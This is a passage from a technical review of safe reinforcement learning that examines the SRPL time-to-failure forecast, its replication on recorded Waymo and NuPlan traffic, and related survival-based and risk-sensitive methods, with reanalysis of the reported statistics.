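Mani and colleagues tested SRPL by comparing existing algorithms with and without its forecast. In their main experiments, the forecast raised average task performance and lowered costs for every algorithm they measured, though several of the cost reductions were small. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) later tested SRPL on recorded city traffic, where it helped some algorithms and harmed others.

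### The original experiments

The experiments used four main tasks. In the SafeMetaDrive simulator, a car follows a route through traffic, each collision has a cost, and the cost limit is 1 per episode. The other three were the pen task, with a limit of 0.1, and PointGoal1 and PointButton1 from Safety Gym, each with a limit of 10. Mani and colleagues added the forecast to CPO, CRPO, Sauté RL and TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with a PID-controlled multiplier, and trained each version five times from different random seeds. Both the policy and the S2C model started with random weights, so the agent had no prior knowledge of danger.

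The table shows the results for CPO, with the spread over the five runs. Driving costs and pen drops are totals over all of training, and the cost rate is the cost per 100 training steps. The last column gives approximate p-values from Welch's t-test, assuming the spreads are standard deviations. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if SRPL had no effect.

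| Measure | CPO | CPO with SRPL | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, success rate | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | ×5.3 | 0.06 |
| Driving, total cost | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 | −26% | 0.01 |
| Pen, return | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 | +73% | 0.02 |
| Pen, drops | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 | −28% | 0.01 |
| PointGoal1, return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | +86% | 0.02 |
| PointGoal1, cost rate | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 | −7% | 0.09 |
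| PointButton1, return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 | +143% | 0.07 |
| PointButton1, cost rate | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.05 | −7% | 0.01 |

Five of the eight differences are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The increase in driving success is the most striking result but also one of the less certain. A spread of 0.34 around a mean of 0.47 suggests that the agent learned to drive well in some runs and hardly learned at all in others.

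In all 16 pairings of the four algorithms with the four tasks, the version with SRPL had both better average task performance and a lower average cost. This is unlikely to be due to chance, even though results on the same task are not fully independent. SRPL did have one advantage, because Mani and colleagues tuned settings such as the S2C model's batch size and update frequency but took most of the baseline settings from open-source libraries.

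In Safety Gym, the forecast improved task performance far more than safety. If episodes lasted the usual 1,000 steps, CPO's average training episode had 16.1 unsafe steps without the forecast and 14.9 with it, both above the limit of 10. TRPO-PID's average fell from 10.9 to 10.7, while its return rose from 2.96 to 7.31. These averages include the early episodes, so the final policies may have been safer.

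The theory that safe agents fail because they are too cautious also fits only some of the results. It fits TRPO-PID in Safety Gym, which had a low cost rate but earned little reward. But CPO on the driving task completed fewer than one route in ten and still collided often. That agent was bad at driving, and the forecast seems to have helped it both learn the task and take useful risks.

Mani and colleagues also tested two off-policy algorithms in Safety Gym for 2 million steps: CVPO, and CSC, which filters out actions with a high predicted risk. The forecast sped up learning for both. They could not get CVPO to train stably on the pen task or the four-legged Ant robot. On three running robots, where a fall counts as a failure, the benefit varied. With the forecast, CRPO on Ant earned a similar return with far fewer falls, while CPO earned a higher return with only slightly fewer falls.

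In another experiment, they varied how strongly the algorithm prioritised safety by changing CPO's cost limit or CSC's initial Lagrange multiplier. Stricter settings reduced both failures and return. For a given number of failures, the agents with the forecast kept more of their return, and this advantage grew as the settings became stricter. Cen and colleagues found the same pattern with feasibility scores.

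### Sauté RL and the uninformative budget

In the pen task, the remaining budget that Sauté RL adds to the agent's input stays the same until the hand drops the pen, so it gives the agent no warning of the failure. Mani and colleagues suggest that this is why Sauté RL did so badly on this task and the driving task. The Sauté RL agent dropped the pen 9,100 times, compared with 6,667 for CPO, and its total driving cost was 10,170, almost four times CPO's.

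In Safety Gym, where the budget of 10 runs down gradually, Sauté RL had the lowest cost rate of the four unmodified algorithms on both tasks. But its average return on PointButton1 was −1.45, so it avoided danger while mostly not doing the task.

A time-to-failure forecast can change before the first failure, so it should give Sauté RL information that the remaining safety budget doesn't. Adding the forecast reduced pen drops by 31 percent, to 6,316, and driving cost by 15 percent, to 8,682. That driving cost is still more than four times that of CPO with the same forecast, so the forecast evidently doesn't make up for weaknesses in the rest of the algorithm.

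### Which parts of the forecast matter

Mani and colleagues tested the distribution and the use of older data separately by giving CPO three different inputs:

- The probability that the current policy will enter an unsafe state, as a single number, did not improve performance. They point out that CPO already learns this information in its own cost critic.
- A distribution over the steps to failure, trained only on the current policy's episodes, improved performance.
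- The same distribution trained on recent past episodes as well, which is the full SRPL method, improved it further.

In their view, older data helps both by covering more states and by making the forecast change less each time the policy changes, which gives the policy a steadier input to learn from.

This supports the argument for a distribution, since the first two versions both describe the current policy. But the experiments didn't include a single number trained on past episodes, such as the average number of steps to failure. Such a number would also cover more states and change more slowly, and might provide much of the same benefit.

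Two further tests on the driving task varied the safety horizon and the bin size. With bins of two steps, success and cost improved as the horizon grew to about 50 steps, then levelled off and got slightly worse. Mani and colleagues think the longer input may explain the decline. With a horizon of 40 steps, smaller bins improved both measures. The main driving experiment used bins of four steps, so its results may understate what the method can do.

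Mani and colleagues acknowledge that SRPL can miss danger beyond the horizon, such as at the start of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state, but consider such cases untypical of robots.

### Cameras, new tasks and new limits

In the main experiments, the PointGoal1 agent sensed its surroundings with simulated LiDAR, which measures the distance to nearby objects. Mani and colleagues also trained agents that used a depth camera or a colour camera. Hazards are harder to learn from images because an image contains many more numbers than a LiDAR reading.

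| Sensor | Return, CPO | Return, with SRPL | Cost rate, CPO | Cost rate, with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Depth camera | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48 | 1.66 ± 0.10 |
| Colour camera | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33 | 1.70 ± 0.37 |

Calculated from these means, the cost rate fell by 7, 13 and 15 percent. The paper gives reductions of about 20, 27 and 30 percent, which match the reductions in cost above the limit. With 1,000 steps per episode, a limit of 10 corresponds to a cost rate of 1.00. On LiDAR, the excess above that rate fell from 0.61 to 0.49, or by 19.67 percent, which is exactly the printed figure. The other two percentages fit the same calculation. The paper also reports CPO's return with LiDAR as 6.45 here but 6.25 in the main results.

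Mani and colleagues conclude that the forecast matters more as observations get more complex, but the absolute gains in return are almost equal, at 5.2, 5.7 and 5.6. The relative gain grows from 80 percent with LiDAR to 220 percent with the colour camera because CPO's own return falls. The reduction in cost rate does grow, from 0.12 to 0.30, but with the colour camera the spread between runs is larger than the reduction.

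They also tested whether a forecast learned on one task is useful on another. They trained the S2C model on PointButton1 and moved it to PointGoal1, after merging the separate LiDAR readings for each kind of object so that both tasks had inputs of the same size. A new policy trained with the unchanged forecast learned faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner. Its final performance was worse than with a forecast trained on PointGoal1 from the start, because the two tasks have different hazards. Continuing to train the transferred forecast on PointGoal1 closed most of this gap and kept the faster progress towards the limit.

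The forecast again sped up learning when the policy was transferred too, most of all if the forecast continued to train. A forecast learned under a limit of 10 also helped under other limits without retraining, which is plausible because the labels don't depend on the limit. However, all these tests use the same robot in two similar environments, so they provide little evidence about transfer to a very different environment.

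### Recorded traffic from Waymo and NuPlan

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested SRPL on recorded driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of NuPlan. A simulator replayed the scenes with other vehicles that could react to the agent. For each dataset, they used 5,000 scenarios for training and another 1,000 for evaluation. The Waymo scenarios are busier, averaging 85 vehicles compared with 52 in NuPlan.

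The agent earned rewards for progressing along its route, staying close to the lane centre and reaching its destination. Collisions and driving off the road each had a cost of 2 per step. The forecast covered 60 steps in bins of two, following the finding that longer horizons and smaller bins work better for driving. It came from a copy of the S2C model that was updated only periodically, which kept the policy's input steadier.

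They trained five algorithms for 3.84 million steps with four random seeds each. CPO, CRPO and the PID method had also been in the original study. PPO-Lag and P3O, which adds a cost penalty to the PPO algorithm, were new. Each table cell gives the average without SRPL and then with it. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant in their tests.

| Algorithm | Waymo, cost | Waymo, success | NuPlan, cost | NuPlan, success |
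|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52* | 0.88 → 0.82* | 3.26 → 1.33 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| PPO-Lag | 2.03 → 1.54* | 0.81 → 0.90* | 1.57 → 1.15* | 0.72 → 0.66* |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.67 → 0.92* | 2.49 → 5.17* | 0.52 → 0.71* |
| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60* | 0.82 → 0.83 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 0.92 → 0.74* |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25* | 0.89 → 0.93 | 3.24 → 2.75* | 0.78 → 0.85* |

On Waymo, SRPL reduced cost for four of the five algorithms and raised the success rate for four. On NuPlan, it reduced cost for three and raised it for two, and it lowered the success rate for three. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. With SRPL, CRPO's cost on NuPlan more than doubled and its success rate fell sharply.

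Average cost and the frequency of failure can move in opposite directions, as they did for TRPO-PID on NuPlan. With SRPL, the car left the road in 20 percent of scenarios instead of 48 percent, but the average cost doubled. The extra cost must have come from collisions or from longer periods off the road.

All the trained agents were far less safe than the recorded human drivers, whose replayed trajectories had an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan. The lowest average cost for a trained agent on Waymo was 1.15, from TRPO-PID without the forecast.

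### Why CPO did worse

CPO benefited greatly from SRPL in the original driving task, but here it completed fewer scenarios with the forecast than without it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's limits on each policy update may combine with the forecast to make the agent too cautious in complex traffic, even though SRPL was meant to reduce excessive caution. CPO's lower cost on both datasets fits this explanation.

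The baseline success rates were also very different. In the original study, plain CPO reached its destination in about 9 percent of episodes, so it had a lot of room to improve. On Waymo it already succeeded in 88 percent of scenarios. In the new results, TRPO-PID had the lowest success rate on both datasets and gained the most from SRPL, improving by 25 and 19 percentage points. CRPO had the highest success rate on NuPlan and lost 18 points there when SRPL was added.

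This pattern could mean that a forecast mainly helps agents that are struggling, but random variation between training runs would produce a similar pattern. Even if SRPL has no effect, an unusually bad run without it will probably be followed by a better run with it, and an unusually good run by a worse one. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much each algorithm's results varied between its four seeds, but the table gives only the variation between scenarios.

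### What the significance tests cover

Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared two agents by running both on the same 1,000 scenarios and applying the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size and direction of the difference in each pair. The 1,000 pairs can show whether two trained agents differ on scenarios of this kind, but not whether training with SRPL usually produces a better agent. For that question, each training run is one observation, and there are only four per version.

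Suppose we train plain CPO twice with different seeds, and the two agents succeed in 85 and 89 percent of scenarios. If the second agent succeeds in 70 scenarios where the first fails, and the first succeeds in 30 where the second fails, the difference is highly significant even though the training method was the same. A significant result in the table could also be due to different seeds.

They made no correction for multiple comparisons because they considered each algorithm a separate question. With five algorithms, two measures, and evaluation on both the training dataset and the other one, there are 40 tests. If SRPL had no effect, about two would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Since 29 were significant, the missing correction matters much less than the choice of scenarios as the unit. But in ten of those 29, SRPL did worse, with a higher cost or a lower success rate.

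The reported effect sizes are also hard to interpret. For PPO-Lag on Waymo, success rose from 0.81 to 0.90, with an effect size of 0.85, where anything above 0.5 counts as large. They define it as

$$r = \frac{|z|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z$ is the test statistic and $n$ is the sample size. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so the test uses only the scenarios in which the two agents had different outcomes. If SRPL won $b$ of these and lost $c$, then, ignoring small corrections,

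$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

An increase of 0.09 over 1,000 scenarios means that SRPL's wins exceed its losses by $b - c = 90$. The effect size is then at most $\sqrt{90}/\sqrt{1000} = 0.3$, which it reaches when SRPL has no losses. A value of 0.85 is possible if $n$ counts only the scenarios with different outcomes, for example 98 wins and 8 losses. The effect size would then measure how one-sided the changes were, and it could be large even if the success rate changed little.

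### Unfamiliar traffic and noisy sensors

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also evaluated each agent on the dataset it hadn't trained on. Agents trained on NuPlan generally did badly on the busier Waymo scenes. Transfer from Waymo to NuPlan went better in some respects. For example, CPO with SRPL had a success rate of 0.83 and a cost of 0.86 on NuPlan after training on Waymo, compared with 0.78 and 1.33 after training on NuPlan. More varied training data may explain this.

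The benefit of SRPL again depended on the algorithm. From NuPlan to Waymo, it reduced cost for two of five algorithms and raised success for two. From Waymo to NuPlan, it reduced cost for four and raised success for three, but P3O's success rate fell from 0.75 to 0.56. Across all 20 comparisons, including those on familiar data, cost fell in 13 and success rose in 11, close to the 10 expected by chance. In the original study, both measures improved in all 16 comparisons.

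The results with sensor noise are more favourable. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the LiDAR readings and ran the Waymo-trained agents on 500 scenarios at each noise level. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every level they tested. At low and moderate noise, the agents with SRPL also earned higher rewards.

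They attribute this to the forecast steadying the policy. To check, they compared the actions that CPO chose for 100 observations with and without noise. SRPL reduced the variance of the actions by 3.5 percentage points when the noise was 1 percent of the sensor range, and by 79.7 points when it was 10 percent.

The forecast comes from the same noisy readings, so it gives the agent no new information about the road. It can still help if the S2C model's output changes less than the readings do, for instance because a small error rarely moves a predicted failure into another bin. Another possibility is that the SRPL agent drove more cautiously and so had more room for error. Real sensor faults may differ from independent random errors, since fog or lens flare can distort many readings in the same direction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya leave tests of such faults for future work.

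### Costs in the worst episodes

Neither study of SRPL reports a tail measure, such as CVaR or a high percentile of episode cost. This omission matters little for the pen task and the running robots, because an episode has at most one failure, so a lower total means fewer training episodes failed. In the driving and Safety Gym tasks, an episode can incur costs repeatedly, and the averages don't show how the costs were distributed.

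The standard deviations in the Waymo results give a hint. They are three to five times as large as the means, which indicates that a minority of scenarios had very high costs. From the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ we can calculate

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Z]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $Z$ is the total cost of a scenario. If we pick one unit of cost at random from all the scenarios, this is the average total cost of the scenario it came from. A high value means that most of the cost comes from a few very bad scenarios.

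| Algorithm on Waymo | Mean (SD) without SRPL | Mean (SD) with SRPL | Concentration without SRPL | Concentration with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 (6.38) | 1.52 (4.58) | 22 | 15 |
| PPO-Lag | 2.03 (8.03) | 1.54 (7.13) | 34 | 35 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 (3.97) | 1.22 (4.52) | 15 | 18 |
| CRPO | 2.61 (9.13) | 1.60 (7.89) | 35 | 41 |
| P3O | 1.96 (6.65) | 1.25 (5.57) | 25 | 26 |

For CPO, SRPL reduced both the average cost and its concentration. For PPO-Lag, CRPO and P3O, the average fell by a quarter or more, but the remaining cost was at least as concentrated in bad scenarios as before. The forecast seems to have made costly scenarios less common for these three algorithms without making them less severe. A scenario with a cost of 26 has up to 13 steps with a collision or off the road. A few extreme scenarios can shift these figures a lot, so small differences, such as between 25 and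 26, mean little.

Standard tools and measures can hide such scenarios. Both studies built on the OmniSafe library, and the episode cost plots in its *Case Study* omit points beyond three standard deviations. *CSPO* (2026) goes further than most by measuring how often an algorithm exceeds the limit and how quickly it recovers, but it calculates both from the average episode cost in each round of training.

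### Related experiments in 2026

The Waymo and NuPlan study appears to be the only independent test of SRPL so far. Several 2026 papers tested related ideas. Of these, *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) has the most similar experiments, with two of the same Safety Gym tasks, two of the running robots and the same four baseline algorithms. Three of its four authors had worked on SRPL. The paper cites SRPL but does not compare the two methods, so we don't know which works better or whether they would work well together.

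SHAPO changes how the agent learns and leaves its input unchanged. Before each update, it finds a slightly different policy that is expected to do worse, and calculates the direction of the update from there. This gives more weight to rare actions that turned out badly. In a simplified case, actions are drawn from a normal distribution, and one of them lies three standard deviations from the mean. If that action has an advantage of −10, an ordinary update pushes the policy away from it with a strength of 30, and SHAPO with a strength of 39. If the advantage is +10, SHAPO pulls the policy towards it with a strength of only 23.

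Unlike the SRPL study, the SHAPO study treats avoiding rare, very costly episodes as a separate goal and reports percentiles of episode cost. SHAPO lowered the 95th percentile on the Ant robot. On the two-legged Walker2d, the 95th percentile stayed near 1, so the paper reports the 80th instead. A fall ends the episode on these robots, so the percentiles mainly indicate whether more than 5 or 20 percent of episodes end in a fall and don't measure how severe the falls are.

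Another option is to add the forecast to the agent's objective. *Arrive and Survive* trains a network to estimate the probability that the agent will still be running at a randomly chosen future step, and the agent earns a higher score for actions with a higher estimate. On a task where a humanoid robot walks to a goal, this change alone raised average survival from 114 to 397 steps and time at the goal from 14 to 289. Giving the estimate more weight generally made agents survive longer, but its effect on reaching goals varied between tasks. The safety gains were much larger than SRPL's in Safety Gym, but the comparison is loose because the baseline's only incentive to avoid failure was the lost time at the goal.

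Work on other kinds of learned input has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues used the same Lagrangian method to train agents in Safety Gym on either raw states and actions or a learned summary of them. The summary improved reward and safety on some tasks. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a robot learned inside a model that predicts what its camera will see. Adding predicted future states to the estimates of reward and cost raised the rate of safe success on one task from 48 to 50 percent, but lowered overall success from 60 to 58 percent. The paper suggests that prediction errors accumulated and made the estimates noisier.

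## Whether the forecast answers the rare-failure problem

Mani and colleagues designed SRPL mainly to make safe agents less conservative, and they kept the limit on expected cost. A policy can meet that limit and still cause a disaster in one episode out of a hundred. The forecast could help if it signaled the danger beforehand and the agent learned to respond. That depends on what the S2C model can learn from past episodes and on what the agent gains by acting on the forecast.

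### The same policies stay feasible

Let $f(s)$ be the forecast for state $s$ once the S2C model has finished training. An SRPL policy chooses actions with probabilities $\pi(a \mid s, f(s))$. If the state records everything relevant, then $s$ determines $f(s)$, and we can define a policy without the extra input that acts identically:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s, f(s))$$

Both policies have the same occupation measure, so they have the same expected return and expected cost. The forecast therefore doesn't change the set of feasible policies or the best return achievable within the cost limit.

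Suppose the cost limit is 10. A reckless policy has a return of 12, with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and no cost in the rest. A careful policy has a return of 11 and no cost. The reckless policy's average cost is 10, so it is feasible, and because it earns more, it is the better solution of the CMDP with or without the forecast. If the forecast helps the agent learn better, it makes the agent more likely to find the reckless policy.

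The best reply is that agents rarely get near the optimum. In Safety Gym, CPO's average training cost was above the limit, so its immediate problem was learning, and SRPL offers a way to make learning easier. Failures during training also matter in themselves, and the forecast reduced them. This is a good defence of SRPL when failures are frequent enough to supply plenty of examples, but when they are rare it holds only if the forecast can anticipate them.

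One of the two exceptions to the equivalence comes from network size. The equivalence assumes that a policy can be arbitrarily complex, but the policy network usually has only two hidden layers of 64 units. The S2C model is a second network of the same size, and together the two can represent rules that the policy network alone cannot. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gains, though, since a separate network that supplied only the probability of failure did not help CPO.

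The other exception is when the robot cannot observe everything. If someone walked behind a shelf three seconds ago, a forecast based on earlier observations would contain information that the current camera image lacks. The S2C model uses only the current observation, so it would need a memory to make such a forecast.

### Forecasts from earlier policies

The S2C model trains on episodes from many versions of the policy. For a given state, its forecast approximates

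$$\sum_k w_k(s)\, P_k(T = t \mid s)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps to failure, $P_k$ is its distribution under policy $k$, and $w_k(s)$ is the share of the stored visits to $s$ that came from policy $k$. This mixture covers more states than fresh episodes alone, but part of it is always out of date.

An outdated forecast can be too pessimistic, as with a robot that has become better at driving through an aisle, but it can also be too optimistic, which is more dangerous. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 visits to a corner. On the first 900, the robot drove slowly and never crashed. It has since learned to take the corner fast, and it crashed within four steps on 10 of the last 100 visits. The forecast gives a 1 percent chance of a crash, but the current risk is 10 percent. SRPL is supposed to make agents bolder, and the forecast is most likely to understate the risk just after they become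 bolder.

A smaller buffer would catch up sooner but would also lose rare failures sooner. If a failure happens once in 10,000 episodes and the buffer holds 1,000, it contains an example only about a tenth of the time. Once that example drops out, no data contradicts a forecast of complete safety. A buffer of 30,000 episodes would contain at least one example 95 percent of the time, but many of its episodes would come from policies the agent abandoned long ago. The designer could keep failures longer than safe episodes, but the forecast would then overstate the risk unless the training corrected for their extra weight.

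### Danger beyond the horizon

Suppose the one-way track that Mani and colleagues describe is 200 steps long and the robot cannot turn around. With a horizon of 80 steps and four-step bins, the last bin starts at 77 steps. At the entrance, an accurate S2C model therefore puts all the probability in that bin, just as it would on an open floor. The forecast first changes when the robot is 76 steps from the end, after it has spent 124 steps on the track and when no action can save it.

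The agent still has the cost signal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected cost at the entrance is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so CPO's cost critic can in principle learn to avoid the track, but the forecast doesn't help it do so. Heim and colleagues' measure, which counts the actions that can still avoid failure, would be 0 along the whole track.

Walking robots may not typically face such dangers, because they fall soon after they lose their balance. But a drone that has flown too far to return on its battery may stay in the air for hundreds of steps before it crashes.

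A longer horizon need not make the input much larger. Nine bins could cover 1,024 steps if each bin after the second were twice as wide as the one before. Getting the labels is harder, because only the first state of a 1,000-step episode has a full 1,000 steps after it.

### How bad the failure will be

The S2C model predicts the time to the next unsafe state of any kind. Suppose a robot has a 5 percent chance of hitting a cardboard box within four steps in one place, and the same chance of hitting a person in another. The model would make the same forecast for both places. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider degrees of safety, and that most safe reinforcement learning methods do not handle the nuances of harm well.

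The constraint doesn't supply the missing information either, because every unsafe state has the same cost. A higher cost for hitting a person would make the constraint distinguish the two places, but the agent would have to work out from the raw state which kind of collision the forecast was about. Training a separate S2C model for each type of harm would solve this, but the model for injuries would have the fewest examples to learn from.

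### Few failures and unfinished observations

If one failure happens in 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, then with a horizon of 80, at most 76 of the 10 million states get a label that indicates approaching danger. In Safety Gym, the S2C model trained on batches of 5,000 states, so only about one batch in 27 would contain any of the 76. All 76 come from the same failure, so they show the network only one way to fail.

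In safe episodes, the problem is different because SRPL labels even the last few states with the full horizon, although nobody knows what would have happened next. Five steps before the time limit, we know only that the robot did not fail within the next five steps. Observation ends before a failure, which is called *censoring*, so the data give only a lower bound on the time to failure.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with such data by working one step at a time. The *hazard* at step $t$ is the probability of failing at that step, given no failure before it. The *survival curve* gives the probability of lasting beyond step $t$, which is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

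$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \left(1 - h(k)\right)$$

Suppose a robot visits the same state 100 times and we want to estimate the probability that it fails within two steps. It fails at the first step on 10 visits. The time limit ends 45 of the other 90 visits before the second step. On the remaining 45, the robot fails at the second step 9 times.

| Step | Visits under observation | Failures | Hazard | Survival curve |
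|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 45 | 9 | 20% | 72% |

The estimated probability of failure is therefore 28 percent. If we count the 45 unfinished visits as safe, which is how SRPL labels them, we get 19 failures in 100 visits, or 19 percent. Discarding them gives 19 failures in 55 visits, or 35 percent, which is too high because the robot survived the first step on every discarded visit.

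For SRPL, the size of this bias depends on the horizon's length relative to the episode's. If failures are rare and equally likely at every step, a horizon of 80 in episodes of 1,000 steps understates the average risk by about 4 percent, and a horizon of 40 in episodes of 100 steps understates it by about 19 percent. In Safety Gym the error is therefore minor compared with the shortage of failures. But a designer who extended the horizon to 1,000 steps to cover the one-way track would understate the risk by about half.

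The hazard calculation assumes that the reason observation ends is unrelated to the danger. This holds for a fixed time limit, but not when a supervisor stops the robot just before it hits someone, because the stopped runs are the most dangerous ones. Treating them as ordinary censored runs would make the robot look safer than it is.

### Learning hazards from censored runs

A neural network can learn hazards directly. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, recast the problem of reaching goals as survival learning, and *Survival Reinforcement Learning* extends their method to agents that learn while they act. In both, the event is reaching a goal, so a short time is good. The network predicts the hazard at each future step. If a run reaches the goal at step $t$, the training maximises

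$$\log h(t) + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \log\left(1 - h(k)\right)$$

and if observation stops after $c$ steps without the goal, it maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{c} \log\left(1 - h(k)\right)$$

An unfinished run therefore affects only the hazards for its observed steps. With failure as the event, this training would give hazards of 10 and 20 percent in the 100-visit example. Its loss could replace the S2C model's loss without any other change to SRPL.

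*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) explains why an agent also needs the runs in which the event never happened. Two actions may take equally long to reach a goal when they succeed, even though one succeeds far more often. A model that learns only from arrival times gives both the same score. Similarly, if every crash on two routes comes after 50 steps, crash times alone do not distinguish a route with crashes on half of all trips from one with a crash on one trip in 1,000.

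Predicting one event well does not protect against another that the objective leaves out. When *Survival Reinforcement Learning* rewarded only the first arrival, a simulated humanoid with 32-layer networks reached its goal in every episode, but it lunged at the target, fell, and spent almost no time there. After a change that made it stay for 32 consecutive steps, it spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

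Bohlinger and Peters address the same problem by also predicting the probability that the agent will be near the goal at each future step, which is zero after a fall. They weight this prediction by the share of training examples whose episode ends early, for instance in a fall, so the weight shrinks as falls become rare. If one example in 10,000 ends in a fall, the weight is 0.0001, and this part of the objective has almost no influence on the policy.

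In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, the network predicts the whole distribution of arrival times, but the policy learns only from a discounted sum of it. The paper lists this as a limitation. SRPL instead gives the policy the whole distribution but leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

### Survival as part of the objective

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) is an early example, from medicine, of an objective that includes the time to failure. A small neural network uses a patient's condition and treatment to estimate the hazard of death, and the probability of surviving each step replaces the fixed discount factor. An outcome 50 steps ahead has a weight of 0.61 if the hazard is 1 percent per step, but 0.08 if it is 5 percent. A treatment that raises the hazard therefore reduces the weight of all later outcomes. The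 method assumes that the hazard model is accurate, so its results can be no better than that model.

Safe-CRL, the method in *Arrive and Survive*, applies a similar idea to robots that learn to reach goals. It starts from contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to match each state and action with states that came later in the same run. The agent then favors actions that match its goal. If a run ends in a fall, the matches come only from the steps before the fall, but the standard method gives them the same total weight as the matches from a long run. So an action that leads to a fall shortly after the robot reaches the goal can score as well as one that keeps the robot upright.

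The missing quantity is the *survival mass*, the probability that the agent is still running at a random future step:

$$Z(s,a) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{h-1}\, P(T > h \mid s, a)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a run that fails after 10 valid steps has a survival mass $Z$ of 0.10, and one that fails after 300 has 0.95. The standard method treats both as 1, which inflates the value of the short run tenfold and hardly changes the long one. Safe-CRL corrects this by adding the logarithm of its learned estimate of $Z$ to each action's score. It also gives short runs less weight in training, but this has a much smaller effect.

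Time at the goal rose from 277 steps with the standard method to 684 on a task with a four-legged robot, and from 8 to 474 on one where a humanoid had to avoid pits. The share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at least once rose on seven of the 12 tasks and fell on the other five.

These are large improvements, but the standard agents failed often. To see what Safe-CRL does about rare failures, suppose an action causes immediate failure with probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing. It multiplies $Z$ by $1-p$, so the score changes by $\log(1-p)$:

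| Probability of failure | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.105 |
| 0.01 | −0.010 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 |

For small risks, the penalty is practically equal to the probability of failure, as it would be with an expected cost, so the agent will accept a one-in-10,000 risk of failure for any gain in score above 0.0001. The designer also cannot set a limit, and *Arrive and Survive* states that the method does not address constrained problems or costs that don't end the episode.

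Safe-CRL also has a censoring problem. If the random future step lies beyond the time limit and the agent has not failed, Safe-CRL labels the agent a survivor. With a time limit of 1,000 steps, this applies to about 10 percent of the samples from episodes that reach the limit. The paper suggests the correction from Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues as future work.

### Maximising the chance of staying safe

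Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, drop the limit on expected cost altogether. They object that it spreads the danger in one state over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep its distance at every moment, because a collision takes only one step. Their safety objective is the long-run rate at which the probability of having stayed safe declines:

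$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \log P(\text{no unsafe state in the first } n \text{ steps})$$

If the hazard is 0.001 at every step, the probability of lasting $n$ steps is $0.999^n$, and $\lambda$ is about −0.001. A late failure counts as much as an early one, and safe steps cannot make up for an unsafe one. The highest possible value of $\lambda$ is 0. Under the paper's assumptions, any value below 0 means the agent will eventually fail, and maximising $\lambda$ only postpones the failure.

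At each step the agent chooses a regular action for the task and an emergency action for safety. The algorithm evaluates each emergency action as if it were paired with the worst regular action. The regular controller learns more slowly and minimises the average cost of the task, using transition probabilities adjusted to describe runs that stay safe.

Lin and colleagues prove that the learned safety values converge to the correct values. If every safe state has an emergency action that blocks all unsafe moves, the policy that always picks the best emergency action never fails. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on an average, but it applies only after training has converged and exploration has stopped. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, including dangerous ones, in every safe state. It also requires a finite number of states, all reachable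 from one another without leaving the safe set.

The experiments used a grid of 25 cells and a simplified Safety-Gymnasium task with 169 safe states. The theory does not cover the simplified task because not all of its states are reachable from one another. The agent could choose a shield that blocked every unsafe move but slowed progress. Across 100 training runs in each environment, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero, whereas agents trained with two earlier methods that used Lagrange multipliers often entered unsafe states. The agent therefore learned when to use a perfect shield, which real robots seldom have.

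To avoid switching back and forth between similar emergency actions, the agent keeps its current one unless another scores higher by more than a fixed margin. If a shield is perfectly safe and the current action fails once in 10,000 times, their scores may differ by only about 0.0001, so with a larger margin the agent can keep the riskier action. The objective also treats all unsafe states alike, so it does not account for the severity of failures.

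### Spreading one stop signal over an episode

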